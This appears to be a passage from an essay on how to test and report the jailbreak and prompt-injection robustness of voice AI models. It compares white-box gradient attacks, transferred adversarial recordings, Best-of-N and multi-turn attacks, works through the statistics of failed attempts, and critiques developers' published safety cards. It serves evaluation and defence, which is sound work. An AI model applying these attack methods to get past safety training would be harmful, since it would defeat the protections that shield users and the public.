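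I have two reservations about the 4 percent. First, OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and Carlini and colleagues warn that using the same attack for training and testing is likely to overestimate robustness. Second, the exercise covered prompt injection, and the paper describes attacks through text and images but none through sound. Wallace and colleagues write that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injections.

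A developer testing its own model with full access can turn off the filters, run as many tries as its budget allows and compute gradients. But it also has an interest in failing to break the model. The people who built the 13 defences in Tramèr and colleagues' study were mostly academics with less money at stake, and they still missed attacks that used only well-known tools.

Even with access to a model's weights, gradients aren't always the best way to attack it. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on text unreliable, because text consists of separate words and a small change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect. They generally recommend searching over the text itself. Sound varies smoothly, and gradients have worked well on open speech models, so a thorough white-box test of a voice model would use both gradients and search.

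Unlike the developer, outsiders with the weights have an incentive to break the model, since breaking a famous model makes a better paper than failing to. Several groups would also make different mistakes, so if they all failed after a serious effort, I would be fairly confident in the model, at least against the kinds of attack they tried.

### Comparing white-box and transfer results

A transfer test and a white-box test of the same model can have four combinations of results.

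| | Transferred recordings fail | Transferred recordings succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks built on the model's own weights fail | The model may be robust | The white-box test was faulty |
| Attacks built on the model's own weights succeed | The model is vulnerable, but these outsiders couldn't exploit it | The model is vulnerable, including to outsiders |

The top right result looks odd because attackers who hold the weights can also play the transferred recordings, so they should never do worse than attackers who don't. It does happen, though, and it means something went wrong with the attack that used the weights. Athalye and colleagues list it as one of the signs of obfuscated gradients.

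An outsider can learn from a transfer test only whether recordings made on other models work against the closed one. If they fail, the model could be robust, or it could still be vulnerable to recordings built on its own weights. Qwen2-Audio, for example, resisted nearly all transferred recordings but not those built on its own weights.

GPT-4o-Audio belongs in the bottom left too, although no outside group has had its weights. Best-of-N succeeds against it, and anyone with the weights could run the same attack, so a white-box attacker would also succeed. Direct queries can therefore prove that a closed model is in the bottom row, but not that one is in the top row. Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse.

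### How much a run of failures can exclude

Suppose a tester sends a request to a model $n$ times and never gets a harmful answer. By the earlier formula for repeated tries, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the success rate per try. The largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

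If 1,000 jailbreak attempts all fail, the success rate per attempt could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, the 95 percent confidence limit given by the rule of three. At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 95 percent chance of at least one success. A tester who stops at 1,000 failures therefore can't rule out that an attacker making the same number of attempts would probably succeed.

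More generally, if the attacker has $m$ tries, the highest chance of success that the test leaves open is

$$1 - 0.05^{\,m/n}$$

| Failed tries in the test | Highest rate per try | Attacker with 30 tries | Attacker with 1,000 tries | Attacker with 7,200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 9% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.9% | 26% | 88% |
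| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.1% | 3% | 19% |

These are worst cases, and a model that never fails would pass the same tests. But a developer who wants to promise that an attacker's chance of success is below 5 percent needs about 58 failed test attacks for every attempt the attacker might make. For an attacker who can make 7,200 attempts, that is roughly 420,000 test attacks on a single request.

The calculation also overstates the model's robustness if the tester spreads the tries over many requests. A test might send 50 requests 20 times each, 1,000 tries in all, to a model that never answers 49 of them but answers the remaining one 5 percent of the time. The test would find nothing 36 percent of the time ($0.95^{20}$). An attacker who tried that one request 100 times would have a 99 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

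A bigger problem is that the limit applies only to the kinds of attack the tester tried. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have less than a 0.1 percent chance of catching the failure, but an attacker looking for it may find it quickly. Ten thousand replays of old jailbreaks would produce a reassuring number from the formula, but we would learn little about what an attacker could do with a new one.

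People disagree about how large a budget to assume for the attacker. Nasr and colleagues assume a great deal of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They wouldn't call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could defeat it in a day. I think that standard is right for a filter proposed as a solution to jailbreaks. It seems less suitable for a voice service, where the owner can close accounts and an attack that takes 50,000 tries may never happen. Publishing the success rate at several budgets would let readers apply whichever standard they prefer.

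### What OpenAI discloses about GPT-Live

The system card that OpenAI published in July 2026 for GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini, the voice models in ChatGPT, has two kinds of evidence. One is a set of scored tests. OpenAI took real recordings from users who had agreed to share them and compared the new models with those behind the older Advanced Voice Mode. It also wrote difficult requests from its own safety policies and turned them into speech. The scores run from 0 to 1, with higher being safer. These are the ones for illicit behaviour, the category closest to the requests in jailbreak studies:

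| Model | Real users' requests | Synthetic requests |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Voice Mode | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| GPT-Live-1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Advanced Voice Mode mini | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-Live-1 mini | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Some of this apparently large improvement is surely real, but OpenAI built the real-user test around cases where the older models weren't yet giving ideal responses. This makes it somewhat like a transfer test, because OpenAI took cases that suit one model's weaknesses and tried them on another.

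In an extreme case, two models each fail on 5 percent of requests, but on different ones. On a test made up only of the older model's failures, the older model would score 0 and the newer one close to 1, though they are equally safe. The selection in the real test was much milder, since Advanced Voice Mode still scored 0.74, and I don't know how much of the gain it explains. OpenAI warns that the scores don't reflect how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

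The synthetic test also concentrated on areas where OpenAI expected its existing models to do badly. Its one clear advantage is that the models definitely received audio. For the real recordings, OpenAI writes that it transcribes the audio, generates the model's response and then evaluates it. If the model received the transcript instead of the recording, that test would miss anything in the sound beyond the words.

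OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases, but the card's results allow a rough estimate of the upper limit. On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 on real users' requests and the older model scored 0.88, a drop OpenAI describes as not statistically significant. If OpenAI scored each case as a pass or a fail and used the usual 5 percent threshold, that category can't have had more than about 300 cases. With 300 cases and a score of 0.97, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 5.6 percent. That is precise enough to show progress on known problems, but it gives very little information about rare failures.

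The other kind of evidence is red teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. OpenAI used internal and external testers in several languages. It turned off the system-level safeguards, which is right for this question because they were then attacking the model itself. The testers first tried a version with no safety training as a baseline, then ran two more rounds as OpenAI added protections. The topics included scams, impersonation, self-harm and "audio-specific perturbations".

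The card doesn't explain those last three words. They could mean background noise, pitch changes or perturbations computed from the model's weights, which would be very different tests. OpenAI concludes that the later rounds "validated that the mitigations we built to address the identified issues are robust".

This claim covers only fixes for problems the testers had already found. It also can't be checked. OpenAI doesn't state what kind of attacker its testers were imitating, and Carlini and colleagues argue that a robustness claim without a threat model is often impossible to disprove. The card contains no attack success rates, number of tries or testers, description of the attacks, or white-box results. I would count the scored tests as replayed attacks, and the red teaming as adaptive queries with an unknown budget.

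The gaps have reasonable explanations. Describing a successful attack in detail could help someone repeat it. OpenAI also judged that neither model, without its other models, could plausibly reach its "High" level of risk for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, so it may have seen less need for elaborate testing. But publishing the number of attempts and successes would not help an attacker, and Wallace and colleagues published success rates by number of attempts for OpenAI's text models in the same month.

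### Alibaba and Google

Alibaba gave more figures for its own real-time voice model in *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026). The tests include two sets of multi-turn attacks, with 200 sessions each, and 50 sessions with human testers who adapted to the model's replies. The table shows how often each model behaved unsafely.

| Test | Qwen-Audio-3.0 | Qwen-Audio-3.1 | OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
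| Multi-turn attacks in Chinese | 80.5% | 26% | 42% |
| Multi-turn attacks in English | 63.5% | 23.5% | 30% |
| Human testers | – | 8% | 4% |

These results are more useful than a general assurance because readers can work out how much to trust them. If the sessions are treated as independent, the gap between Alibaba's new model and GPT-Realtime-2 is about 3.4 standard errors in Chinese, which is hard to explain by chance, but only about 1.5 in English, which chance could explain.

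OpenAI's model did better in human testing, with two unsafe sessions against the other model's four, but chance could easily produce that difference. Each of five testers ran one session in each of ten risk categories. The 95 percent confidence interval for two unsafe sessions out of 50 is about 0.5 to 14 percent, so even the better result is compatible with an unsafe rate of one in seven.

A success rate of about one in four is also much higher than the failure rates on single requests. On a public list of 939 English requests that a model should not answer, Qwen-Audio-3.1 responded safely 95 percent of the time. A company that reported only its results on this list would make its model look much safer.

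Alibaba wrote both multi-turn attack sets itself. The drop from 80.5 to 26 percent between versions could reflect a real gain in robustness or training on attacks much like those in the test, and results on a fixed set can't show which. The attacks worked through conversation, without computed perturbations, so they don't directly address the transfer question.

Google's published descriptions are more general. The March 2026 model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live mentions "a range of evaluations and red teaming activities" carried out with internal safety teams (Google DeepMind, 2026). The August card for the Gemini 3.5 Audio models uses nearly the same sentence (Google DeepMind, 2026). Outsiders cannot check a claim worded this way. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Model Evaluation* (2026) describes benchmarks for skills such as following instructions through a long conversation, not for resistance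 to attacks.

Any result for a Google voice model would also go out of date quickly. Mediasat's *Gemini 4 Live and Live Translate* (2026) reports that Google announced Gemini 4 Live, the successor to Gemini 3.8 Live, on 2 December 2026. That makes at least three live voice models in a little over eight months. Developers can adjust how much the new model thinks before it answers, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*. Thinking for longer might make a model's refusals more or less reliable, so a result at one setting may not hold at another.

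### Letting outsiders in

The false claims about image and speech defences came to light because outsiders could run the defences themselves. Tramèr and colleagues studied 13 defences, and the inventors of each had published their code or supplied it on request. The team sent its findings to the inventors, and all who replied agreed that the attacks worked. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can run the code to check a claim about GPT-Live or Gemini 4 Live.

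*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who have a model's weights can mount stronger attacks and study its internal workings, and that documents about its training and deployment help them decide what to test. For voice models, such access would also let auditors tell whether the model or a filter refused a request.

The main objection to sharing a model's weights with auditors is that the weights could leak, which would make perturbations easier to build. But a company can give auditors much of what they need while keeping the weights on its own computers. It could run the auditors' code there and return only the finished recordings and the scores. For a voice model, the auditors would need the model's replies before any filtering, and gradients all the way back to the waveform.

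Partial access would help as well. Nasr and colleagues distinguish full access from two kinds of black-box access, one where the attacker sees only the final output and one where the attacker also sees the probabilities the model gives to possible words. Those probabilities show whether an attempt came close, which makes a search much more efficient. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI's own attacker often has them. An outside auditor who sees only refusals has a harder job than the company's internal testers, so the auditor's failure to break the model is weaker evidence that it is robust.

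Companies may also worry that a successful white-box attack will make headlines even though no real attacker could repeat it. The concern is fair, and a report should state what access the attack needed. But the company should still want the result, because it shows how much of the product's safety depends on the weights never leaking.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators could in principle do everything described here. Whether they will do it for voice depends on which models they get to examine and what they prioritize. Evaluators concerned mainly with the most dangerous capabilities would have little reason to begin with GPT-Live, which OpenAI rates below its "High" level when it works alone. I expect them to examine voice late unless someone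 asks for it specifically.

### What a test report should include

Most of what outsiders need costs a company very little to publish, and academic researchers could publish it too. Carlini and colleagues offer a much longer checklist for defences in general, and warn that a bad evaluation can satisfy every item on a list. With that caution, a report on a voice model should include at least the following:

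- The exact model version, its settings and the dates of the test.
- Whether the target was the model alone, the model through a developer API or the finished assistant, and which filters were active. It should also state whether the model could pass work to another one.
- The threat model that the testers assumed.
- The budget, as tries per request, computing time and money, with the success rate at several points along the way. If the testers reused old attacks, the report should identify them and state whether the developer had trained on them.
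- A positive control. For a white-box test, this should include a check that the gradients were usable.
- The judge and its error rates, with some replies checked by people who don't know which condition they came from. The report should define a success precisely enough for another group to apply the same rule.
- Raw counts for each request, including the requests that nobody managed to break. "Zero of 50 requests, ten tries each" allows a reader to apply the rule of three, while "0 percent" doesn't.
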